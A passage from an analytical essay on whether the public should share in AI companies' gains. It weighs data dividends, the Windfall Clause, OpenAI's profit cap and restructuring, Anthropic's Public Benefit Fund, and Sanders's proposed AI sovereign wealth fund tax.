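The remaining explanation is that free services already compensate users for their data. The American Action Forum cites a study that found American adults spent 437 billion hours on ad-funded media in 2016. Valued at the wages they could have earned instead, that time was worth at least $7.1 trillion. By the same method, Facebook is worth about $6,600 a year to someone who spends 20 hours a month on it and earns the average wage of $27.71 an hour.

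These figures are far too high to take literally. The $7.1 trillion is more than a third of the United States' economic output in 2016, and most people could not have spent those evenings earning a wage. The figure also covers all ad-supported media, not only companies that collect personal data.

Experiments give a better idea, although their results vary widely. In one, Facebook users wanted more than $1,000 to give up their accounts for a year. But when the economist Caleb Fuller asked people what they would pay to use Google, most said they would pay nothing. He estimated that the company could raise only $14 million to $15 million a year by charging, compared with its parent company's annual revenue of about $136 billion. Consumer Reports' *Social Media Survey* (2019) found that about 12 per cent of Facebook account holders would pay for the service to avoid advertising targeted with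 their data.

So people value these services highly when asked to give them up but hardly at all when asked to pay for them. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran his own version of the experiment, thinks this is because people are used to getting them free. Part of the $1,000 must also reflect the harm of being left out while one's friends stay on Facebook, more than the benefit Facebook provides.

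Even if the figure were $1,000, it would not settle who should get the advertising profits. Most households would pay much more than their water bill if the alternative were no water, and governments still limit what water companies earn. Users can benefit from a service while the company makes very large profits. The argument is also weaker for AI. Someone who wrote a blog in 2010 received nothing from the companies that later trained models on it, though she can now use a free chatbot like everyone else.

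It does explain the form that payment takes. AT&T could offer money for attention because it already billed its customers and could take $10 off. Facebook has no bill to reduce, so a dividend would mean sending out cash, which no competitor is forcing it to do.

### The explanations against the record

The table compares the seven obstacles with twelve cases. A "small" payment is under $100 a year per person. "None known" means there seems to be no record of opposition, and "law" includes serious legal risk as well as prohibition. Several entries are judgement calls.

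| Case | People received | Small payment | No clear owner | Few against many | Privacy groups opposed | Law in the way | No firm plan | Free service in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's dividend | Nothing | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Stern's commission bills | Nothing | None planned | Yes | Yes | None known | No | Yes | Yes |
| Working Group's tax | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
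| Yang's project | Nothing known | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Glazer's fee | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Partly | None known | Yes | No | Yes |
| Illinois platform charge | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reddit's licence fees | Nothing | Yes | No | Yes | None known | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driver's Seat | Nothing known | Unknown | Yes | No | None known | No | No | Yes |
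| Datacoup | Up to $96 a year | Yes | Yes | No | None known | No | No | No |
| Gyeonggi | 120 won, once | Yes | Yes | No | None known | No | No | No |
| Bartz authors | $2,203.56 a book so far | No | No | Yes | None known | Partly | No | No |
| Alaska | $1,000 in 2025 | No | No | Yes | None known | Yes | No | No |

Four of the obstacles were present in cases where people got paid, so none of them is enough by itself to prevent payment. Gyeonggi and Datacoup paid people for data even though the sums were small and nobody had settled who owned the data. Alaska still pays a dividend even though the oil companies were few and rich and the residents were many. Alaska also replaced its first dividend within months of losing in the US Supreme Court, so a government that wants to pay can sometimes work around a legal problem.

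Ownership does not guarantee payment either, since Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and got nothing.

The cases provide much less evidence about the other three explanations. Every scheme that paid had a firm plan, but this is true almost by definition, because a scheme has to set an amount before it can pay anyone. Privacy groups clearly opposed only Newsom's and Yang's ideas, and both faced so many other obstacles that the effect of the opposition cannot be isolated.

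The free-service explanation matches the outcome in all twelve cases, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Twelve cases are few, five of them come from California, and I counted Driver's Seat's app as a free service though it was arguably just a benefit of membership. A second explanation fits just as well. Platforms get the data by offering a free service, so by the time anyone asks for a dividend, the company already has what it needs. Authors, Alaska and Datacoup's users still had something to withhold, and Gyeonggi sold data from its own card scheme.

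The best test of the two explanations would be companies that charge full price and still keep the data. Carmakers are the nearest example. Tesla's customers pay for the car and receive no money for their driving data, which suggests that control of the data matters more than the free service. But Jones and Tonetti think that the exclusive use of the data already lowers the price of the car, so the example is not clear-cut. The 2019 poll is also slight evidence for the control explanation, since people who felt fully compensated by free services would presumably not have favoured a dividend by 45 to 28.

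Control over data cannot explain why the new state taxes pay residents nothing, because a state can impose a tax without anyone withholding their data. Olson's theory explains this better. Once a tax passes, the money goes to legislators who have schools and deficits to pay for, and no organised group is asking them to send it out as cheques. Even in Alaska, where residents have been getting cheques for more than forty years, the legislature kept most of the money in 2026.

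## What have AI developers promised to share, and what binds them?

AI developers could pay the public a dividend without waiting for legislation, and the largest say they intend to share their gains. As they prepared to sell stock in 2026, they said sharing was imperative because AI could disrupt jobs and livelihoods, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). They are offering an AI dividend rather than a data dividend, because payments would not depend on whose data trained the models. The value of such an offer depends on who can enforce or change it, who receives the money and when the first payment is due.

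### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and other AI governance researchers, proposes the most carefully designed promise, but no developer appears to have made it. A company would commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits too big to earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the harm that the same AI had caused.

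In a longer report in 2020, the group measured a company's annual profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It offered a set of brackets as an illustration. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, which gives these figures:

| Profit as a share of world output | Annual profit today | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
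| 0.1 to 1 per cent | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | Above $12 trillion | 50 per cent |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. A company that earned $200 billion would give away 1 per cent of $80 billion, or $800 million, which is about 10 cents for each person alive. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe $10.8 billion from the second bracket and $160 billion from the third, which together come to about $21 per person.

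A company could owe the first payment without the kind of breakthrough that the clause is about. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. Under these brackets, it would already have owed over $100 million, or less than two cents per person. The lowest bracket is out of date, and any company signing today would probably want it to start higher.

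A board might sign because the promise costs little while large profits are unlikely, and it earns the company goodwill now. If directors see one chance in a thousand of a year with $2 trillion in profits, the $171 billion they would owe has an expected cost of $171 million. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way in case taxes do not capture enough of a monopoly's windfall, and as a way for developers to show that they are working for the common good. It also makes an argument familiar to supporters of a data dividend, that sharing profits compensates people for the labour and creativity behind the training data.

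A signature also proves less when windfall profits look remote, because the company gives up almost nothing by signing. It will have to pay only when the profits arrive, which is when its directors will most want to renegotiate.

The other difficulty is that companies can have large revenue without much profit. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had spent about $5 billion on short-term computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A promise to share profits would have produced nothing that quarter. Even if all its revenue had been profit, a year at that rate would have brought in $68 billion, less than the $120 billion at which payments begin. Anthropic has also committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing in all. Developers that are racing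 each other have good reason to spend whatever they earn on more computing, so a promise based on profits may pay nothing for many years while the company's owners grow very rich as their shares rise in value.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise and later withdrew it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected a lower multiple for later investors. A first investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. According to press reports in 2023, OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

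In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Yang's project, and its investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

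Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion (the real total is not public). The table leaves out the warrant.

| Total that OpenAI pays out over its life | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
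| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the restructuring if OpenAI becomes merely one of the world's largest companies, and far worse if AI produces wealth on the scale the cap was meant to share. The warrant would make up only part of that difference. Defenders of the restructuring can fairly say that $130 billion in shares is worth more to a charity than a claim that might never have paid out. But OpenAI gave up its promise to share the proceeds of extreme success just as investors had begun to think such success plausible.

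The nonprofit had considerable formal power to resist because its directors controlled the whole company. In November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated Altman, according to Fortune (2026). The directors most focused on safety lost their seats. Many of those employees held stakes in the company's future profits, so a board that tried to enforce a strict cap on those profits would probably have faced the same threat.

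The Foundation has begun to spend. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). That is a large sum for philanthropy but less than 1 per cent of the $130 billion. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets each year. At that rate the Foundation would spend $6.5 billion a year, although shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

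### Proposals that commit OpenAI to nothing

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI also suggested that governments could share the gains through a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses adopting the technology, and might distribute the returns to citizens. The paper left open where the fund's money would come from.

Altman came nearer to an answer that summer. He met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a plan for the public to own part of companies like OpenAI through a wealth fund, according to an Associated Press report carried by WBOC. President Donald Trump told reporters in June that he would meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public. By early July Altman was floating the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) summarised in *OpenAI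 reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*

A chief executive who suggests an idea to a newspaper or a senator does not bind the company to it. This proposal also depended on rivals joining in, which gives each company a reason to wait for the others. That reason is fairly weak for a gift of shares, because a company that issues new shares and gives them away spends no cash and can buy as much computing as before. The cost falls on existing shareholders, whose portion of the company shrinks by 5 per cent.

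### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic did something similar on its own three months later, though the shares would go to a body it owns. On 18 October 2026, it committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), subject to stockholder approval. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and the company gave workers affected by AI as one example. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

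The company filed for a stock market listing eight days later. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a comparison of the two documents by a website built with Anthropic's model, found that the filing describes the transfer as complete. Anthropic had contributed 846,840,960 non-voting shares, 5 per cent of the total on 30 June. The filing does not mention a stockholder vote, so it is unclear whether one took place.

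The fund can also grow. Each time the share price rises 50 per cent above the last milestone, the board may add up to 2 per cent more. The rule works like this:

1. The starting point is the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public, which was $83.
2. The first milestone is therefore $124.50, the second $186.75 and the third about $280.
3. The price must close above a milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and the average over the ten days before the new shares are issued must be above it too.
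4. The board then decides whether to add any shares, and how many up to the limit.

Because of the 90-day requirement, the first addition cannot come before about April 2027. If the price passed all three milestones and the board added the maximum each time, the fund would hold about 11 per cent of the company. Anthropic contrasted this with giving executives ever larger share awards as a company grows. The structure borrows from those awards, but reaching a target does not entitle the fund to shares, as it normally would an executive.

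Anthropic's headline figure was larger, at roughly 20 per cent of its shares for the public good, but only 5 percentage points of that are new. The other 15 or so come from the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which Fortune (2026) describes as 80 per cent of their wealth, and from a scheme in which the company matches shares that employees pledge. About half the staff take part in the scheme, and the matching cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025.

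Developers have also committed smaller sums to specific projects. In June 2026 Anthropic announced $200 million for research into AI's effect on jobs and the economy, including trials of policies that might help. It also set aside $150 million for a fellowship programme that places people early in their careers with nonprofits. At least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude, and Anthropic will pay the fellows. The research fund equals about 26 hours of the company's third-quarter revenue, but unlike the larger pledges, it has a definite amount and purpose.

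Amodei has called for more from governments. In an essay published alongside the June announcement, he supported "mechanisms such as universal basic income" if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, and suggested funding them with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. These proposals don't commit his company to sharing its own money, though they may make it harder for the company to oppose such taxes later.

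### What 5 per cent would pay

Investors paid $83 a share when Anthropic listed, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). At that price, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion. The fund's stake has fallen to 4.7 per cent of the company because Anthropic has issued more shares since June, including those it sold in the listing.

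If the fund spent 5 per cent of its value each year, the most that Alaska's legislature may take from its oil fund, it could give away about $3.5 billion. Split equally, that is about $10 a year for each American or 42 cents for each person alive. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation six months earlier, in May, as $965 billion. A fund worth 5 per cent of that, spending at the same rate, would have paid about $7 a year for each American or 30 cents for each person alive.

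Even with the other pledges added, the payment would be far below Alaska's. If the whole 20 per cent went into one fund, it would hold about $300 billion and pay each American $44. Paying every American $1,000 would require a fund of $6.8 trillion, more than four times Anthropic's value when it listed. If the share price passed all three milestones, the company would be worth about $5 trillion, and a fund holding 11 per cent of it could pay each American about $81.

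Those sums assume equal payments, which Anthropic has not proposed. Payments only to people who need them would be much larger per person. In June about 4.3 per cent of American workers, or roughly 7 million people, were unemployed, and $3.5 billion would give each of them about $500. If unemployment reached 10 per cent, as in one scenario in Anthropic's policy proposals, the same money would give each unemployed person about $200, although Anthropic's shares might be worth far more if AI had displaced that many workers.

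Alaska's fund holds a broad mix of investments, while Anthropic's fund holds shares in one company. Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the fund can raise money only by selling shares. To spend $3.5 billion in the first year, it would have to sell about 42 million shares, a twentieth of what it owns. If the share price rose by more than about 5 per cent a year, the fund's total holding would still grow in value despite the sales. If the price halved, the amount the fund could give would also halve.

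### Who can hold them to it

The promises differ less in generosity than in whether anyone outside the company has a say.

| Promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Who receives | First payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Whoever the contract names | The parties to the contract | People worldwide | When annual profit passes about $120 billion |
| OpenAI's profit cap | State attorneys general, in principle | OpenAI, which dropped it in 2025 | OpenAI's nonprofit | None |
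| OpenAI Foundation's shares | State attorneys general | The Foundation's board, with state oversight | Health, jobs, AI resilience and community projects | At least $1 billion expected by March 2027 |
| Altman's 5 per cent for US funds | Nobody | Altman | The US government | No date |
| Anthropic's fund | Large shareholders, at most | Anthropic's board | Nobody named so far | No date |
| Anthropic founders' 80 per cent | Nobody, as far as outsiders can tell | Each founder | Causes the founders choose | No date |
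| Anthropic's $200 million | Nobody outside the company | Anthropic | Researchers | No date published |

The OpenAI Foundation's shares have the strongest legal protection because they belong to a charity. State attorneys general can go to court if a charity's directors misuse its assets, and those of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring. They secured several conditions but let the company drop its cap on investors' profits. Attorneys general can stop a charity's assets from passing into private hands without compensation, but here they did not preserve the original promise, and ordinary citizens have no part in the process.

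Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Until the board approves a governance structure, the board decides what the fund pays out, and the fund may sell its shares or give them to someone else. Anthropic does not count the shares as outstanding while its subsidiary holds them, so for accounting purposes the gift has not yet happened. The company chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. This flexibility is useful because a charity may struggle to justify paying cash to people who are not poor, which would rule out something like an Alaskan dividend. But this form also brings less outside scrutiny. Limited liability companies have to disclose less than foundations do, and Brian Mittendorf, who chairs accounting at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the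 public benefit harder to assess.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over a failure to strike this balance, so the people a fund might pay cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. They would have trouble showing that a duty to develop AI responsibly includes a duty to hand out money by a certain date.

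The remaining safeguard is the company's own governance. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Those directors could insist on a payment schedule, named recipients and an independent overseer, which is probably the best protection the fund has now. But that protection is not secure, because the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

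The founders' personal pledges depend on them keeping their word. American courts will sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, usually when the charity has relied on it, but no particular charity has a claim if the donor has not yet chosen which causes to support. Some of the founders may have signed stricter commitments in private.

Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's structure and governance in the coming months. The most important change would be to transfer the shares irrevocably to a body Anthropic does not control. The fund would then have its own claim on the company's value, and a later board could not take that claim back.

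### How voluntary pledges have turned out

The closest comparison for the founders is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. The promise is a moral one with no legal force. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing Washington think tank, reported that 8 of the 22 American signers who had died had given away half of their fortunes. It found that only one couple among the original signers still living, Laura and John Arnold, had met the target. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires had become 283 per cent richer since 2010, before adjusting for inflation.

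The think tank campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, and its figures for living signers are weaker evidence of broken promises than they look, since those people still have time to give. The 14 who died without giving away half are much stronger evidence. The growth in living signers' wealth also points to a problem unrelated to bad faith, which is that fortunes can grow faster than their owners give them away. Someone with $10 billion whose investments grow by 10 per cent a year can give away $500 million every year and still get richer. Founders of AI companies face an extreme form of this problem. Anthropic's value, for example, rose by more than half between May and November 2026.

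Google is the nearest precedent for the corporate fund. Before the company went public in 2004, its founders told investors that it intended to devote about 1 per cent of its equity and profits to philanthropy. Google ran the resulting organisation, Google.org, mostly inside the company so that it could invest and lobby as well as donate. Google did fund it, but the New York Times reported in 2011 that the company had scaled back its early ambitions in global health and poverty and turned towards engineering projects closer to its own business.

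Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan also chose a limited liability company in 2015, when they promised to give away 99 per cent of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has since given away billions of dollars. It has also dropped most of its work on social causes to concentrate on biomedical research, and a free school the couple had founded for poor families in California announced it would close. None of this broke the pledge, because the couple had never promised the money to anyone in particular. An AI company that wants to help displaced workers this year could just as legitimately switch to medical research in five years.

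In July 2023 OpenAI made a smaller promise, to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported the next year, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team had never received close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Like the pledges to share wealth, the promise set a percentage that no outsider could check.

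Some voluntary pledges have worked well. In 2006 Warren Buffett promised a set number of shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, to the Gates Foundation and four family foundations, to be given in yearly instalments of 5 per cent of the remaining shares. He made those gifts every year for the next two decades, and the Gates Foundation alone received more than $40 billion. He had named the recipients, fixed the number of shares and set the dates, so anyone could check each July whether he had paid. In 2024 he changed his plans for the part he had left open, saying that his gifts to the Gates Foundation would end when he died and that his children would decide where the rest of his fortune went.

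## What would a public AI fund change?

A public AI fund would hold shares in AI companies, or collect a tax from them, on behalf of a whole country. The developers' own pledges depend on boards and founders keeping their word, whereas a fund created by law could collect whether or not a company agreed. Most of the plans politicians proposed in 2026 also avoid having to put a value on people's data, the problem that troubled Newsom's officials, by giving the public a claim on the companies instead.

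Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has the most detailed plan. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argued that AI draws on everyone's knowledge and that the public should therefore own part of it. He wanted companies to pay in stock because it is worth far more than their profits. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would work like this:

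1. The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI. That includes data centres, chips for AI, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations (ten million billion billion).
2. A company that also has other businesses, as Google does, must separate its AI business within 90 days.
3. The AI company issues new shares to the government until the government owns half of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million.
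4. A commission of seven people manages the shares, votes them and places directors on the companies' boards.
5. Each year Congress may spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment.

The bill would create an AI dividend but justify it with the argument for a data dividend. According to its findings, a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. Yet a company that makes chips or warehouse robots would give up the same half as a developer whose models were trained on that work.

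Sanders is the bill's only sponsor, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It seems to have gone no further. Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

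Other politicians took up the idea in 2026. The Texas Senate candidate James Talarico campaigned for an "AI dividend", the British politician Liam Byrne proposed a fund for the United Kingdom, and Newsom called for a national one. President Lee Jae-myung's idea is to reward South Koreans who use a national AI service. It is unusual because each person's payment would still depend on the data they supply.

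### Where $1,000 a person would come from

Sanders's fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Spending 5 per cent of that each year would provide $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. That is as much as Alaska's 2025 dividend and more than ten times what Datacoup offered.

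The bill only authorises Congress to spend the money and does not guarantee the payment, so legislators would have to approve an amount every year and decide how much of it to send as cheques. Alaska's dividend shrank under the same arrangement, as the payments listed in the bill's findings show.

Raising the cash would be harder still. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from AI companies' dividends. Anthropic, for example, was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed. The fund's half would be worth $750 billion, and a 5 per cent annual payout would come to $37.5 billion. Anthropic would have to pay its other shareholders the same amount, for a total of $75 billion a year. That is more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it does not plan to pay dividends.

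The commission might still sell some shares, since the bill does not plainly forbid it, but each sale would reduce the public's stake and votes. It could also use its votes to demand dividends, which would leave the companies less money to spend on computing. The $1,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the fund could pay if AI companies became very profitable, but a poor estimate of what it could pay next year.

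Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if AI shares fell in value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would have no investment to lose. But if share prices halved, the $1,000 would become about $500, and families who had come to rely on the money would bear that loss.

In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. Sanders's fund would also differ from those two funds because it would hold only AI companies and would be discouraged from selling them.

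The sums are also small beside the wages that AI might replace. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, a British magazine, which doubts that any fund could keep up. The $350 billion equals about 3 per cent of those wages. If AI replaced many workers and the profits went to AI companies, their shares would probably rise a great deal, so the fund would grow as people came to need it. But if competition drives down the price of AI, most of the gains could go to the businesses that use it, and the fund would own no shares in those.

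### Half the votes

The president would choose the commission's seven members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. The Senate would have to confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders would write every list, although Sanders's office calls the names bipartisan. Senior members of the other party would have a right to be consulted on five of the seven seats.

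The fund's votes would change who runs these companies. Anthropic's seven founders, who now control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, would be left with about 25 per cent. With half the votes, the government could block any ordinary decision, and it could often win one because some shareholders never vote. Its directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency, even at the expense of profits. Other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

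American Action Forum, which also criticised the data dividend, warns that this could weaken competition. American law bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, but the bill would put government representatives with identical goals on every large AI company's board. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. If the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed a model on safety grounds, outsiders could hardly tell whether they had coordinated or had followed the same instructions. People who worry about a race between developers might welcome the delay either way.

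The fund's two purposes could also conflict. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a commission that delayed a profitable model would probably lower the share price and therefore everyone's payment. A regulator that owned no shares would not face this conflict, and the government would still need such a regulator for companies below the threshold.

Many of the other critics object to state ownership itself. Vincent collected several of their responses. Reason, a libertarian magazine, attacked the stock tax and the voting shares, and the Washington Post's editorial board was sceptical of any public stake. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned about nationalising the industry. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that Trump had opened the door to Sanders's plan by taking government stakes in companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public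 Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that such critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership.

Shareholders would almost certainly sue. They could argue that taking half a company is a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. They could also argue that the levy is a "direct" tax, which the federal government must divide among the states by population. That division would be unworkable for a tax on a handful of companies. Sanders's bill describes the levy as an excise on AI activity, which would avoid this requirement if judges accepted the description.

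### Stakes by agreement

President Trump also favours a public stake but has not proposed forcing companies to give one. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, which still did not exist by June 2026, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). On 5 June he described a public stake as a possible "partnership with the American public" and said officials would examine the idea. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. The term usually means giving people assets that earn money, instead of taxing the earnings afterwards and sharing the revenue.

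The companies could provide the shares, as Altman has suggested. Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing, but the administration would probably need either Congress's permission to hold them or a government-affiliated body to do so, according to Fortune (2026). At the valuations Sanders's office used, 5 per cent of the industry would be worth $700 billion. Spending 5 per cent of that each year would give each American about $100 a year.

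A voluntary stake avoids most of the lawsuits and company opposition. But each company would negotiate with a government that also regulates it and buys its products, and might expect favours in return. Scholars writing for the LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal academics, warn of "corrupt backroom deals"; they say Sanders's bill put their idea into practice. A tax would at least set the same terms for every company.

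### What the tax would do to investment

The idea for a tax paid in shares came from a law review article by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, according to Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*. They preferred it to a higher income tax because it also reaches foreign investors and companies with unusual structures, such as OpenAI. The tax does not depend on profits either, so it could collect half of Anthropic's shares while the company was still making losses.

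Economists ask whether such a tax would discourage people from building AI companies. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a working paper on how governments could raise money if AI replaced most paid work, distinguishes the normal return on an investment from rent, which is any return above that. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if it earns them at least 10 per cent a year. If it earns exactly 10 per cent and the government takes half, they get 5 per cent and will not build it. If it earns 40 per cent, the rent is 30 percentage points. A tax that takes half of the rent leaves them 25 per cent, so they still build.

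They favour taxing rents heavily where governments can identify them, including rents from unique datasets. They would avoid taxes on AI chips and data centres for now, because such taxes discourage investment. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would do less harm if only final consumers paid it. They consider sovereign wealth funds a sensible way to prepare for a future in which labour earns much less, because a fund that owns shares gains automatically if AI profits turn out to be enormous. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, compare scenarios with different rates of growth, job loss and inequality, and reach a compatible conclusion, favouring policies that would work across them.

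This only partly supports Sanders's proposal, because Korinek and Lockwood describe funds that invest in AI, while his would take shares without paying for them. An unexpected one-time tax on existing companies might do little harm, because it cannot undo the investment that built them. His office describes the tax as one-time, but it would recur whenever a company issued more shares, including to pay its staff. Each time, the company would have to give the fund an equal number.

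Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after the tax and the fund owns half. The company sells $100 billion of new shares to build data centres that are worth exactly what they cost, which raises its value to $1.1 trillion. The fund still owns half, now worth $550 billion, and the new investors own $100 billion. That leaves the earlier private shareholders with $450 billion, $50 billion less than before. They would come out ahead only if the data centres were worth more than $200 billion, twice their cost. Companies would therefore borrow or reinvest their revenue where they could, which is hard for a young company that is losing money.

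Congress could remove this penalty by having the fund pay for its half of any new shares. In the example, the fund and private investors would each put in $50 billion, and neither would lose. But the fund would then need cash, and could run short just when companies were expanding fastest.

The fund would also hurt start-ups. A company with $199 million in annual AI sales would owe nothing, but at $201 million it would owe the government half of the company. An investor who puts $1 billion into each of ten start-ups might see nine fail and the tenth become worth $20 billion. If the government takes half of the tenth, the investor gets back only the original $10 billion instead of doubling it. Korinek and Lockwood make the general point that what looks like rent may be a reward for taking risks. Exempting each company's first few billion dollars of value would reduce the damage and cost the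 fund little, because most of the $7 trillion presumably comes from a few very large companies.

A company could not easily escape the bill by moving abroad. It would still be treated as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it kept significant business there. Companies that underpaid would face a 60 per cent stake instead of 50. Neither rule would stop founders from starting new companies abroad.

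### A tax on unexplained ability

Vincent has tried to keep the connection with data. He published his proposal on 7 June 2026, after Sanders's article, which he thought had much the same motive as the California plan he had worked on. His proposed tax presumes that part of the value of a highly capable AI system comes from common data, unless the company proves otherwise.

Vincent uses the example of a company with $10 billion a year in rents. It would owe tax on $5 billion, or on $2.5 billion if it could account for half of its data. He doesn't give a tax rate, but at 30 per cent the company would owe $1.5 billion in the first case and $750 million in the second.

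The company would therefore gain by paying up to $750 million a year for the necessary licences. That would help data cooperatives and small publishers, whose main difficulty has been finding buyers who need their permission. However, the tax would raise less as developers licensed more of their data. If they licensed all of it, the public fund would receive almost nothing, and the money would go to people who have something to license. A person who contributed a few hundred ordinary Reddit posts would probably get no more than they do now.

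Tax authorities would set the rules, and accredited auditors would check the companies' evidence. The tax would count revenue in the country where customers use a system, so a company could not avoid it by training its models abroad. Companies could also lower their tax by contributing something to the public, such as data or a model that others may use freely. Vincent calls the plan a tax on unexplained capability and argues that it would avoid the harm economists expect from taxes on computing or automation.

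He acknowledges serious difficulties. Somebody would have to decide which systems count and measure their abilities accurately, and the plan would fail if the companies gained influence over their auditors. Future AI systems might also need much less human data, which would undermine the presumption. The tax is also weak for now because it applies to rents and some leading developers are still losing money, whereas Sanders's tax could collect shares from them immediately.

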